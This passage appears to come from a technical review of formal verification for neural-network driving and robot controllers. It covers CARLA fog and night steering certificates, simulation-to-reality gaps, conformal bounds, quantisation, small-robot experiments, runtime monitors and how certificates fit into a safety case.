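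The verifier's verdict matches the outcome of the simulated drive in all six highway cases and four of the six urban ones. A simple rule, that a network can drive only in conditions included in its training data, predicts 11 of the 12 outcomes correctly, one more than the verifier. The researchers had also made sure in advance that the networks trained on all conditions could drive in them, so half of the outcomes were already known.

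The two mismatches concern the same urban network, in fog and at night. It drove cleanly because each lap kept the condition at one strength. The certificate would also have to cover strengths that change from one position to the next, and the researchers found combinations of strengths that push the average error to 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. These are real counterexamples, so no sound verifier could have certified the network. However, such combinations are unlikely on a road, because the fog would have to thicken and thin in the pattern that pushes the steering the same way each time. A set of combinations that allowed only gradual changes would be more realistic.

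The certification verdict is a poor guide to how well a network drives. In low sun, the same network used all its room in the lane but received a certificate, while at night it stayed within 0.30 metres and did not receive one.

Results may not carry over to another road or even another training run. The tightest bend has a radius of 22 metres on the urban road and 45 metres on the highway. Ghalan and colleagues trained 16 more urban networks on all four conditions, and none passed a stricter driving test.

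### Failures at intermediate strength

The urban network trained on clear images had an average error of 0.69 times the tolerance in full fog and 0.37 times in full low sun, so a check at full strength alone would have approved it in both conditions. The verifier rejected it in both because the errors were largest at intermediate strengths. The average error reached 1.01 times the tolerance in fog at s = 0.41 and 1.87 times in low sun at s = 0.60.

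Ghalan and colleagues present this as the reason the car left its lane. But an error at 41% fog cannot explain a failure at 100% fog, the strength at which the car drove and where the average error was within the tolerance. The highway network trained on clear images apparently shows the same pattern in low sun, since its average error stayed within the tolerance at every single strength. In three of the five failed cases, then, the average error at the strength driven did not indicate the failure. The verifier's verdict was right, but it applied to a condition in which nobody had driven the car.

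The finding about intermediate strengths may still be correct. The researchers plan to drive the car at those strengths, which would be a straightforward way to check it. The low-sun result is the better candidate, because the fog result exceeds the tolerance by only 1%.

### What the average hides

Errors in opposite directions cancel when averaged. If fog makes a network steer too little in every bend, the error points right in left-hand bends and left in right-hand bends. On a road with equal numbers of both, the average error could be close to zero even though the car runs wide in every bend.

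Averaging over the whole lap can also hide a short error in one direction. The urban lap has 133 positions about 14 metres apart, and a car at 20 mph covers 17 metres in 1.85 seconds. An error of three times the tolerance that lasts this long would push the car about 2 metres sideways, far outside its lane. But if it affects only one of the 133 positions, it raises the lap average by just 2% of the tolerance. Averaging over a few seconds at a time would fit the derivation much better, because the tolerance describes an error that lasts 1.85 seconds, not a whole lap.

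The choice of 1.85 seconds also matters. The highway verdicts all stay the same over a fairly wide range of values, including 1.5 seconds, a typical human reaction time. On the urban road, using 1.5 seconds would raise the tolerance by about half, so the errors of 1.01, 1.18 and 1.21 times the current tolerance would all become acceptable. This would correct the verdicts for the last two, whose drives went well, but make the verdict for the first one wrong, because that drive failed.

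Speed has an even larger effect in practice. The tolerance falls with the square of the speed, so if T stayed the same, the tolerance at 60 mph would be a ninth of its value at 20 mph, or 0.09 degrees. A network that passes at 20 mph could easily fail at highway speed.

Unlike tests on individual images, the verifier covers every strength in a range, not only a sample of ten, and it does so in a few minutes on one graphics processor. Ghalan and colleagues instead emphasise the number of situations that one calculation covers. Ten strengths at each of 133 positions give 10¹³³ combinations, too many to drive. But the average is a sum of separate terms, so the worst combination consists of the worst strength at each position, and running the network on 1,330 images would find it.

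### Why a blend is not fog

The standard formula for real fog, named after Koschmieder, is the haze formula from earlier with a haze level that rises with the distance d:

```
h = 1 − exp(−k · d)
```

The number k describes the density of the fog. Suppose a dense fog leaves 50% of the contrast at 20 metres and therefore 3% at 100 metres. Fog of half that density leaves 71% and 18% at the same distances, while an equal blend of the clear image and the dense fog leaves 75% and 52%. Nearby lane markings look about right in the blend, but distant ones have almost three times the contrast they should have. A certificate for every blend therefore does not cover every density of fog.

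Ghalan and colleagues first tried using Koschmieder's formula itself. On the road surface, the formula explained about 85% of the variation in CARLA's fog images (R² = 0.848), so the images looked similar. But the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to CARLA's, so a proof about one would not have applied to the other. This is probably because steering depends on a few pixels along the lane markings, while the 85% figure is for the road surface as a whole. Formulas for night-time images failed in the same way.

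This warning applies to every perturbation set that comes from a formula, including the haze set for speed limit signs. Engineers should check both that the images look alike and that the network's output changes in the same way as under the real condition. The blends automatically pass this test at full strength, because the image at s = 1 is CARLA's own. The researchers do not report the same comparison for intermediate strengths, although CARLA can render lighter fog.

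They also considered real photographs of the same places in clear and bad weather, but these came from separate drives, so the camera positions and traffic differed too. Rain was unsuitable because CARLA draws it with random elements, which a blend of two fixed images cannot represent.

### Invisible changes and a parking car

*Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks in Vision-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Bernardeschi, Lami and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for finding weaknesses in driving networks when an image changes too little for people to notice. The framework provides probabilistic guarantees. It is relevant to attacks on the camera image, but changes this small do not include fog or nightfall.

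Parking has the advantage that the car moves slowly and can usually stop. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues used Marabou to study a network that parks a simulated Audi in CARLA. The network learned by trial and error and reached its parking space in about 96% of attempts. Five times a second, it receives the last five distance measurements from each of 61 lidar rays and sets the throttle, brake, steering and direction of travel.

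The researchers picked three moments with other cars close by, all from successful attempts. For each, they defined two dangerous outputs, such as accelerating hard while steering sharply towards a parked car. Marabou confirmed that the network produced none of these six outputs. But each check used the recorded sensor values, not a range around them. A network has only one output for a fixed input, so running it once would have given the same answer. A verifier becomes useful when it checks ranges of inputs, which Bellotti and colleagues leave to future work.

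They then added random noise to the lidar data and repeated each check 1,000 times per noise level. In one test, the network accelerated hard to the left in 11% of cases. The violations were most common at low and medium noise. At higher levels, the network increasingly kept the car still, although it had not been trained with such noise.

Bellotti and colleagues consider this a safe response because the car could then ask the driver to take over. That is reasonable in a car park if a driver is present. They also count the stationary cases separately, which matters because a car that never moved would pass all six checks without parking.

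## From the simulator to a real vehicle

A certificate computed on simulated images applies to the simulated car. How much it reveals about a real car depends on the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between what the simulator produces and what the real sensors and vehicle produce. The CARLA steering study, for example, rests on at least five assumptions that may fail on a road:

| Assumption about | In the simulated study | In a real car |
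|---|---|---|
| Images | Clear and foggy views from exactly the same camera position | Lens dirt, vibration, changing exposure |
| Sensor timing | Five images a second, and every command takes effect on schedule | Late or missing images, a steering motor that needs time to respond |
| Vehicle dynamics | Constant speed, and no tyre slip in the tolerance formula | Varying speed, load, tyres and grip |
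| Deployed software | The verified network itself steers | A converted version of the network runs on a different chip |
| Operating conditions | Two roads and four kinds of light and weather | Roadworks, worn markings, rain and whatever else turns up |

Some of this regularity came from simulator settings that a real car doesn't have. To make their laps repeatable, Ghalan and colleagues fixed the time step, made sure that each steering command took effect in the intended step, and switched off the gradual loading of surface detail.

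Small deviations from the simulator can matter. If a command takes effect 0.1 seconds late, a car at 20 mph travels 0.9 metres in that time. The steering tolerance is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so driving 10% faster lowers it from 0.0120 to 0.0099.

### How much difference a proof can absorb

If the simulated bound is below the tolerance, the remaining margin can cover differences between simulated and real images. Suppose that a verifier has proved a steering error of at most B for every image in a simulated set. Let η (eta) be the largest distance from a real image to the nearest image in that set, and suppose that the network's output changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the same steering command is right for both images, then

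```
error on the real image  ≤  B + L·η

B + L·η ≤ tolerance      requires      η ≤ (tolerance − B) / L

= (0.0120 − 0.0090) / 0.05

= 0.06
```

The tolerance comes from the CARLA study, and the other values are illustrative. If the car were 10% faster, the tolerance of 0.0099 would reduce the permitted η to about 0.018.

The CARLA bound needs more caution because it limits how much the steering can differ between a foggy image and a clear one, and both real images can differ from their simulated versions. The bound can then grow by 2·L·η, so η must not exceed 0.03.

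Whether 0.06 is a large tolerance depends on how engineers measure distance. If distance is the largest change in any pixel value, 0.06 is about 15 grey levels, and a lane marking that shifts by half a pixel can easily exceed that. With Euclidean distance, 0.06 is tiny. The highway networks in the CARLA study take colour images of 84 by 28 pixels, or 7,056 values, so a distance of 0.06 allows an average change of less than a fifth of a grey level per value. Camera noise with a standard deviation of one grey level would produce a distance of about 0.33. L would therefore have to be far below 0.05 for the argument to work with Euclidean distance.

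L is hard to bound tightly. The product of all the layers' constants is an upper bound, but it is usually far too large. If that product is 5 instead of 0.05, η can be only 0.0006. Engineers could compare the outputs for many pairs of images, but the steepest change they observe is only a lower bound on L, since an untested pair may show a steeper one. Bound propagation can produce a valid L for a region of images, but the region has to contain the real images as well as the simulated ones, and bounds over such a wide region tend to be loose. Networks designed to have a known Lipschitz constant avoid this problem but lose some accuracy.

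A similar calculation works for the motion of the vehicle. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, compare a simple mathematical model of a robot with a detailed simulator at many sample states. Between the samples, they limit the difference with Lipschitz constants:

```
gap ≤ L · (distance to the nearest sample) + fitted gap + allowance for randomness
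```

An earlier method assumed that the simulator always gives the same result for the same command. When the researchers tested a controller designed under this assumption on a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, it collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting position. The new formula allows for randomness but limits only the average next state, so the controller must also leave room for variation around that average. The work also uses the simulator in place of a real robot, so the transfer from the simulator to a physical robot remains unproved.

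### Recorded images and conformal estimates

Engineers can begin testing the image assumption with recordings from real drives, which put nobody at additional risk. To measure η, they need a digital copy of the road and the exact position of the camera for each recorded image. They can then render the clear and foggy views and find the blend closest to the real image. If a is the clear image, d the foggy image minus the clear one, and x the real image, the closest blend by Euclidean distance has strength

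```
s = ((x − a) · d) / (d · d),   limited to the range from 0 to 1
```

For a two-pixel image, let a = (0.6, 0.2), d = (0.2, 0.4) and x = (0.75, 0.45). Then s = 0.13/0.20 = 0.65, the closest blend is (0.73, 0.46), and its distance from x is about 0.022.

This calculation works for recorded images, but η must also cover future images, so engineers can only estimate it. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that makes this estimate without assuming a particular distribution. Suppose engineers measure the distance for 999 real images and sort the results. If a new image comes from the same source, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. The probability that it is no larger than the 990th smallest measured distance is therefore at least 990/1,000, or 99%. If the 990th distance is 0.055, it meets the limit of 0.06.

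The 99% is an average over all the calibration sets engineers might have collected. For any one set of 999, the true share is usually between about 98.3% and 99.5%.

Even 99% coverage is low for a camera that takes ten images a second, because it leaves one image uncovered every ten seconds on average. Consecutive images are also too similar to count as separate samples. It is better to record the largest distance from each drive and apply the same method to these maxima. The guarantee then covers 99% of drives, but 999 calibration distances require 999 drives.

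*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses maxima in this way for a network that estimates a simulated car's position from an image. The method divides the possible positions into M regions and finds a separate error bound for each. It allows each region a risk of α/M to keep the total risk at α. With five regions and a total risk of 5%, each bound must hold with 99% probability. Reachability analysis can then use a small error where the network is accurate and a larger one elsewhere. A follow-up, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), applies the approach over 90 steps and includes blurred images.

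Engineers can also avoid L by running the network on both a real image and its simulated counterpart and measuring the difference in steering, rather than the distance between the images. If the 990th smallest of 999 such differences is below 0.0030, the total stays within the tolerance with the same 99% probability. This is usually more practical because many visible differences between images hardly affect the steering.

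Both versions fail when conditions change. If engineers calibrate on dry days and 20% of rainy images exceed the limit, coverage in rain is 80%, although the calculation still gives 99%. If it rains during a tenth of all driving, the overall share of uncovered images rises from 1% to 2.9%. Engineers can calibrate separately for rain, but only if they thought to record which images were taken in rain.

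Recordings also come from a car that the network was not steering, so they contain few images from positions the network would reach through its own mistakes. Testing on them can show that the network's commands look right, but not that it would stay in its lane.

### Synthetic cabins and real ones

Developers of cabin monitors use computer-generated images partly because children are hard to film. The best-known collection, SVIRO, published in 2020, contains 25,000 scenes of the rear seats in ten car models. Steve Dias Da Cruz and colleagues designed it to test whether a network trained on images from one car works in another, and found that accuracy fell in unfamiliar cars.

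In later work, the group trained networks only on synthetic images and tested them on real ones. For visually simple images, starting from a network already trained on ordinary photographs was enough. More complex scenes required changes to the training, such as showing the network the same people and objects against varied surroundings. The 2021 dataset TICaM is useful for such comparisons because it contains both real and synthetic images of a car cabin. These studies measured accuracy and did not certify anything, so they cannot show whether a certificate for synthetic cabin images would hold in a real car.

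The transfer argument should be easier to apply in a cabin than on a road. Engineers know the position of every seat and can place the same child seat, coat or shopping bag in both the real car and the rendered one. Materials are harder to match, because a driver monitor uses infrared light, in which a dark jacket may look pale. Engineers would have to measure how fabrics and skin reflect infrared light, rather than copy their visible colours.

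As in the seat-occupancy calculation, the number of people limits the sample size. If engineers take the largest difference for each volunteer, they need at least 99 volunteers to support a 99% claim and at least 19 to support a 95% claim. A separate claim about infants requires the same number of infants. A manufacturer with ten infants in its sample can support only a claim of about 91%, however many images it takes of each.

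### The network on the car's own computer

Researchers usually verify a network on a desktop computer, while the car runs a converted version on its own chip. The conversion can change the network's output in several ways.

Even in ordinary computer arithmetic, the result can depend on the order of the steps. In the common 32-bit number format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Errors in a real network are normally much smaller, but a graphics chip may add thousands of products in a different order from the verifier.

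Quantisation causes larger errors. To save memory and energy, engineers often store each number with 8 bits, which allows only 256 values. If weights range from −1 to 1, the values are about 0.0078 apart, and rounding changes each weight by up to 0.0039. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, the errors add up to 3.9 in the worst case. If they were random, they would largely cancel and typically total about 0.07.

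There is no need to accept the worst case for the weights, because they are fixed after rounding. Engineers can simply give the verifier the rounded network. The values inside the network are harder to handle, since their rounding depends on the image. The graph of a rounding step looks like a staircase, but it always lies within half a step of a straight line:

```
v − step/2  ≤  round(v)  ≤  v + step/2
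```

A verifier that uses linear bounds can include this condition at every layer, although the extra half-steps make its bounds looser.

If the steering command ranges from −1 to 1 and the car stores it with 8 bits, rounding can change it by up to 0.0039. That is more than the whole margin of 0.0030 in the earlier example, even without any difference between the images. With 16 bits, the largest rounding error is about 0.000015, which is negligible.

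Engineers can test the conversion by running the same images through both versions of the network and comparing the outputs. This quickly reveals large mistakes, such as swapped colour channels or a different method of shrinking the image. It also shows how long the chip takes to produce an output, which a proof about the network does not cover. Because the test uses only selected images, it can miss a rare rounding failure. Ruling that out requires a proof that accounts for the arithmetic used in the car.

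### Verified controllers on small robots

Small robots are the cheapest way to put a verified network in control of a real machine. In an early experiment, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (*Case Study*, 2019) trained 12 networks to steer an F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car, through a hallway with a right-angled turn. Each network took 21 lidar distances as input. They tried to prove that the car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds from any starting point in a 20-centimetre range, and succeeded for seven of the 12 networks.

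They then drove every network ten times in a real hallway of the same size. Lidar works badly on shiny surfaces, because a reflected beam can make a wall look like open space. The researchers therefore ran the tests once with most of these surfaces covered and once without covers. Adding up their results by verification outcome gives:

| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, normal hallway |
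|---|---|---|
| Seven verified | 64 of 70 (91%) | 47 of 70 (67%) |
| Five not verified | 45 of 50 (90%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |

In the covered hallway, the unverified networks did as well as the verified ones, so the totals do not support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification was strongly correlated with safe driving there. The totals do show that the simulated model was fairly accurate as long as the lidar worked.

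How easily a network could be verified was more informative. The verifier split the range of starting positions into pieces, and for five of the seven verified networks, pieces 0.5 centimetres wide were small enough for the proof to succeed. These networks were safe in 45 of 50 runs in the normal hallway. The other two needed pieces of 0.2 centimetres and were safe in only 2 of 20 runs, although their proofs were just as valid. A proof that succeeds by a wide margin may therefore be a better sign of real-world safety than one that barely succeeds. However, seven networks are too few to be sure, and the training method could also explain the difference, since all five of the easier networks were trained the same way.

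Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five lidar rays near the turn. Two networks that had been safe in 0 and 4 of 10 real runs were then safe in 24% and 51% of simulated runs, while two that had each been safe in 9 of 10 real runs were safe in 75% and 83%. Even knowing the cause, the researchers could not train a network that coped with the missing rays.

A follow-up, *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), learned a model of lidar noise from real scans and added a filter to remove the noise. Across different versions of the noise model, three controllers were safe in 74% to 98% of simulated runs, compared with 80% to 90% of real runs. A fourth was safe in 27% to 32% of simulated runs but never in reality, so the model overestimated the safety of the most dangerous controller. The researchers then verified the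 turn for one of the better controllers, with the noise and the filter included. This is a sensible use of real data because the proof now covers a fault that had caused real crashes.

More recent experiments still show a gap. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on a simulated TurtleBot and ran it 500 times on a Jackal, a larger wheeled robot, in a laboratory with the same layout.

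| Measure | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Collided | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| Moments assessed as safe | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Moments assessed as safe, in runs that ended in a collision | 94.4% | 91.0% |

Collisions became almost five times as common after the transfer, while the safety rate stayed at 99%. He and colleagues take the steady rate as a sign that the safety margins held, but a more convincing explanation is that the rate did not capture whatever had gone wrong.

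At each moment, a verifier bounds the network's commands for sensor errors of up to 0.01. The researchers then take nine commands from that range and simulate how each would move the robot until the next command. They state that the formal guarantee covers only the bounds on the commands. The check assumes that the robot moves as the model predicts, so it does not allow for delays. It also covers only one step ahead, so a robot can pass it repeatedly while heading for an obstacle.

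*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) limits the proof to a small network with two layers of 32 neurons. A large network interprets camera images and instructions in ordinary language, then passes a short list of numbers to the small one. The small network also receives direct measurements, such as 11 lidar distances, and chooses the robot's action. The verifier looks for regions in which the small network acts safely whatever numbers the large one sends. Outside those regions, a program called a shield checks each action and replaces any that is unsafe.

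In three simulated tasks, the robots never violated a safety requirement with the shield in place. Corsi and colleagues then moved the indoor navigation network and its shield to a physical Stretch robot without retraining, and they report that both transferred. However, the design depends on accurate safety sensors. If a shiny wall looked like open space to the lidar, both the small network and the shield would receive wrong data.

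The size of the verified region may help predict how well a controller transfers. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) alternate between training a controller and testing it on random simulated scenarios, enlarging the region of starting states as the controller improves. About 460 random scenarios without a failure give 99% confidence that the failure rate in the region is at most 1%. For a cart that balances a pole, the final region was 6.14 times as large as one from a conventional mathematical proof, or about 57% wider in each of the four state variables. The larger region has only a statistical guarantee, so the two are not directly comparable.

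In physical tests on the cart and a quadrotor, controllers from the last training stage did better than those from the first. Curcio and colleagues see this as evidence that a large verified region is essential for real use. But the later controllers had also trained for longer, which could explain both the larger region and the better performance.

Tests on small robots combine real sensors, delays and motors, and crashes cost little. But they cannot show how a two-tonne car behaves, and the robots' small scale can hide problems. In *ROVER* (2025), a TurtleBot ran at half its original speed in a room a quarter of the simulated size. It reached its goal but turned more often than in simulation. The same steering corrections could be much more serious at road speed.

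### Track, silent running and supervised service

A closed track is the first place to test a full-size car's dynamics. Engineers can check the steering tolerance there without the network by driving at 20 mph, adding a constant steering error of 0.84 degrees, and measuring how far the car drifts in 1.85 seconds. The CARLA formula predicts 0.668 metres. If the real car drifts 0.8 metres, the tolerance is too large, and a certificate based on it does not guarantee that the car stays within the lane boundary.

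Some test tracks can produce artificial rain or fog, so engineers can recreate the conditions in which the verifier found the largest errors. However, each run takes time, and 30 laps without a failure only show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of laps would fail. The track also contains only the hazards the engineers put there.

People should join these tests late. *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems* (Changliu Liu, 2023) describes a similar sequence for industrial robots. A person first interacts with the robot in virtual reality, then the real robot works beside a dummy, and finally it works beside a person. A car maker can use the same order for tests with pedestrians on a track or passengers in a cabin.

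In silent running, also called shadow mode, the network receives live sensor data in ordinary traffic but does not control the car. Engineers compare its commands with the driver's. This covers far more roads and weather than a test track, and it shows how often real conditions fall outside the range for which a certificate holds. However, engineers cannot tell from a disagreement alone whether the network or the driver was right. The network's errors also never make the car drift, so a constant steering error of half a degree, as in the earlier drift example, may look harmless in every comparison.

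Silent running is more informative for cabin monitors. A seat monitor's output does not move the passenger, so its inputs are almost the same whether or not the alarm is connected. Checking the recommended false-alert rate for unresponsive drivers takes 3,000 hours of driving, which a fleet of 1,000 cars could collect in three hours each. Finding missed detections is harder, because somebody has to know who was in the seat. Few recordings will contain a child left behind, so engineers should not wait for such a recording before testing that case.

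During supervised service, the network controls the car while a trained person watches. This is the first stage in public traffic where the network's commands affect the situations it must then handle. Supervised service still cannot show how the car would perform alone, because the supervisor prevents some of the accidents that engineers want to count. Engineers can simulate what would have happened without the intervention, but the result then depends on the simulator again. Supervisors also lose concentration, as the fatal crash in Tempe showed, so the supervised car needs a good driver monitor.

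### A proof that depends on a runtime monitor

Some assumptions can be checked while the car is driving. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues based a proof about an Audi network on such a check. The network outputs a suggested next point on the car's path and the direction the car should face there. It served as a backup to a conventional perception system.

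The researchers wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. But no simple formula describes every image of a right-hand bend, and the whole network was too large to verify. They therefore analysed only its last layers:

1. Train a small second network that takes values from a late layer of the Audi network and decides whether the road bends to the right.
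2. Run the training images through the Audi network, and record the lowest and highest value of each neuron in that layer.
3. Use a verifier to search these ranges for values that make the second network answer "right-hand bend" while the Audi network suggests steering far to the left.
4. If there are none, the property holds as long as every value stays in its range. During the drive, a monitor warns when one does not.

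Separate ranges were often too loose, so the researchers also recorded the difference between neighbouring neurons. Suppose two neurons each range from 0 to 1, and the output is the second minus the first. The ranges alone put the output between −1 and 1. If the two neurons never differed by more than 0.1 in the recordings, adding that limit narrows the output to between −0.1 and 0.1. The monitor then has to check the difference as well.

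Cheng and colleagues used this method to prove some properties, including the one about steering far to the left. They could not prove that the network never produces a straight path in a right-hand bend, and they suspect that the network itself was the reason. For other questions, such as whether there was traffic in the next lane, the second network did little better than guessing. The Audi network's late layers had probably discarded information that was not needed for the path.

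The proof also depends on the second network recognising bends correctly. Suppose 20% of images show a right-hand bend and the second network misses 3% of those. The missed images are 0.6% of the total, so the researchers' formula gives a guarantee for 99.4% of all images. But the guarantee covers only 97% of the images with right-hand bends, which are the ones that matter.

The monitor can miss a dangerous image if the neuron values stay in their usual ranges, and it can also warn too often. By the same ranking argument as in conformal prediction, a new value falls outside the range of n earlier ones with a probability of up to 2/(n + 1). With 100 neurons and 100,000 recorded images, up to 0.2% of new images would trigger a warning, or one image every 50 seconds at ten images a second. The recordings in the Audi study came from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, so driving on another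 road could trigger many more warnings.

Engineers can widen the ranges slightly and repeat the proof, or react only when several images in a row cause a warning. They also have to decide how the car responds to a warning. Safe-SCAD planned a mild response, treating the driver as less attentive when sensor values left the verified regions. A steering system may have to slow the car or use another sensor, and that response needs its own tests. Other monitors should cover assumptions that can't be checked from neuron values, such as the car's speed, the age of each image and the number of missing lidar rays.

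### The certificate's place in a safety case

A certificate enters a safety case as evidence for one narrow claim. Suppose that a manufacturer wants to argue that fog will not push its car out of the lane at up to 20 mph on approved roads. The argument needs several parts:

| Part of the argument | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The steering error stays below 0.0090 in simulated fog | Certificate | An unsound verifier |
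| The car runs the verified network | Version checks, and a proof that includes rounding | A software update or a different chip |
| Real fog changes the steering by at most 0.0030 more | Conformal estimate from matched images | A new kind of fog or a moved camera |
| An error of 0.0120 keeps the car in its lane | Track tests with a deliberate steering error | Higher speed or a narrower lane |
| The car stays within the tested conditions | Runtime monitors, and tests of the response to a warning | A condition that no monitor detects |

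The certificate may be the strongest part of this argument, but it cannot make up for weaknesses in the other parts. If the conformal limit fails on up to 1% of drives and the monitors miss a relevant change on up to 0.5%, the argument as a whole may fail on up to 1.5%. The network may still keep the car in its lane on those drives, but without a guarantee, so the manufacturer needs other evidence for them, such as track results or a record of safe supervised driving.

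The safety case also needs evidence about everything the certificate does not cover. A certificate for steering in fog does not show whether the car detects a pedestrian in fog, whether it brakes in time or what it does if the camera fails. For a child detector, similar gaps include blankets, blocked views and an alarm that nobody answers. Engineers should list these gaps next to the certificate so that an assessor does not mistake a proof about one disturbance for a proof about the whole system.

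Separating the parts also reduces the work needed after an update. If the manufacturer retrains the network, it has to repeat the certification and the rounding check, but it can run the new network on the stored pairs of real and simulated images without driving again. The track measurements remain valid as long as the car has not changed. If the manufacturer moves the camera, the weights stay the same but the images change, so it has to collect new pairs and verify the network on newly rendered views.
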